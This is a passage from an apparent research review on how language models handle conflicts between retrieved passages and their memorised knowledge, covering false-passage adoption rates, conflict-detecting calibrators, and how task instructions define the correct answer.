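| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |

Verify made every model worse on both measures. With true passages, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini lost correct answers mainly by abstaining. Sometimes a model failed on the same question with both the true and the false passage. Asked which caucus two members of Congress tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini abstained when the passage correctly named the America First Caucus, but repeated the invented name "Freedom First Caucus" from the false passage.

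The instruction to prioritize the passage, rather than the check, seems to make models adopt more false answers. On 902 questions about later events, telling models to prioritize the passage without checking it raised the adoption of false answers, and adding the check lowered it in all five models tested. A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and told models to prioritize their own knowledge, restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced on the earlier events. It changed accuracy on true passages by less than one point.

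For events after the cutoffs, however, models answered at most 10% of the questions correctly without a passage, and GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers even with the baseline prompt.

Lai and Huang count the planted answer as a failure even when they prompt the model to put the passage first, so part of the rise under Verify may come from the model following the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers to the passages it had written, although GPT-5.1's grades matched its grades on 92% of a sample of 200.

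### Reporting the conflict

Chen and colleagues argue that a system with conflicting evidence should show the user the competing answers, for instance by listing each one with its supporting documents. The system must first detect the conflict. They tested this ability with *calibrators*, separate classifiers that decide whether the reader should answer or abstain.

They built three kinds of conflict from questions that the reader had answered correctly. In the first, they replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it. In the second, they combined passages that answered two different readings of an ambiguous question. In the third, they combined passages from the 2018 and 2021 versions of Wikipedia that gave different answers. Each test paired the conflicting passages with the original ones, so the calibrator should abstain in half the cases. The table shows the percentage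 of correct decisions, by type of training data.

| Calibrator's training data | Ordinary questions | Altered passages | Ambiguous questions | Different dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reader's own confidence) | 66.3 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 62.9 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Altered passages | 63.6 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 28.6 |
| Ambiguous questions | 59.8 | 42.2 | 87.9 | 79.8 |
| Different dates | 59.1 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 92.9 |
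| All three conflicts | 64.6 | 98.2 | 54.5 | 72.6 |

Each calibrator did best on the kind of conflict it had trained on. The one trained on altered passages did badly on genuine conflicts, even though it had by far the most conflict examples. It may have learned to recognize signs of editing rather than disagreement. Training on genuine conflicts generalized better to the other kinds, and training on all three kinds gave the best average, 72.5%, compared with 32.0% for the reader's own confidence. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the benefit of combined training modest compared with training for each kind separately.

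The scores are hard to interpret precisely. A calibrator that never abstained would be right on half of each paired test, so a score of 4.5% suggests that the figures cover only the conflicting versions, or count a pair only if both decisions are right. The test on different dates also has only 55 pairs. The method checks for disagreement between passages, so it would not flag passages that all agree with each other but contradict the model's memory.

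Later work looks at what the model writes as well as whether it abstains. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how often a response makes a confident claim despite contradictory evidence. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* has models write two to four sentences of justification before they choose an option, where they can mention the conflict. Models can also show the conflict if they are trained to give separate answers from the passage and from memory.

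### What the task asks for

Sun and colleagues argue that no source is right for every task. They put the same conflict into five tasks, each with its own correct response. Applied to the war passage, the tasks would look like this:

| Task | Instruction | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question | The sentence that names Taiwan |
| Passage only | Ignore your own beliefs | Taiwan |
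| Memory only | Ignore the passage | Germany |
| Passage and memory | Combine both sources | Both answers, with the contradiction explained |
| Retrieval | Answer from two passages that disagree | Both answers, with the contradiction explained |

An entity-substitution experiment tests only the passage-only task, but users also ask models to do the other four. GPT-5.2 made errors with both the passage-only and the memory-only instruction, and it also had trouble reporting conflicts. On the retrieval task, it scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradicting passage was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible. Qwen2.5 7B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.2 and 67.1.

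A change that helps models answer from a passage can make them worse at answering from memory. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the passage contradicted the model's memorized answer, models did better on the passage-only task and worse on the memory-only task. Repeating the passage to match the length of the version with the explanation also helped on the passage-only task, and it did less harm to answers from memory. An experimenter who measured only faithfulness to the passage would count the explanation as an improvement and miss the harm.

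The memory-only task does not measure truth either. Its correct response is whatever the model believed beforehand.

### What a swap experiment would have to add

When a model is given only a question and an altered passage, answering "Germany" from memory isn't necessarily a mistake. The T5 readers of 2021 had no instruction about which source to trust, and their training had rewarded the answer "Germany" whether or not the retrieved passage contained it.

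The simplest addition to the prompt is an instruction. The memorized answer is an error if the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage, while the substitute is an error if the prompt asks for the true answer and warns that the passage may be wrong. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed documents less often when the prompt invited it to use its judgment than when the prompt demanded strict adherence. Its confidence in its own answer also mattered more when it was invited to use its judgment. The scoring has to match the instruction too, or a model that follows the instruction will be marked wrong.

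A model told to give the true answer must still decide how far to trust the passage, and most altered passages don't name an author or publisher. Experimenters could attribute the same altered sentence to an official register in one copy and to an anonymous post in another. Treating the two alike would then be an identifiable mistake. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) takes a step in this direction by separately testing claims attributed to the user and claims attributed to a document against the model's memory.

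For facts that can change, the passage also needs a date. If a reliable passage from after the model's training names a new chief executive, the memorized answer is probably out of date and giving it is an error. If the passage is older than the training data, the memorized answer may be the newer one. Who fought in 1917 cannot change, so a date gives no reason to prefer a substituted answer about it. Experimenters would therefore also have to separate facts that can change from facts that cannot. The five entity types used to choose substitutes do not make this distinction, since "person" covers both the current holder of an office and the winner of a past election.
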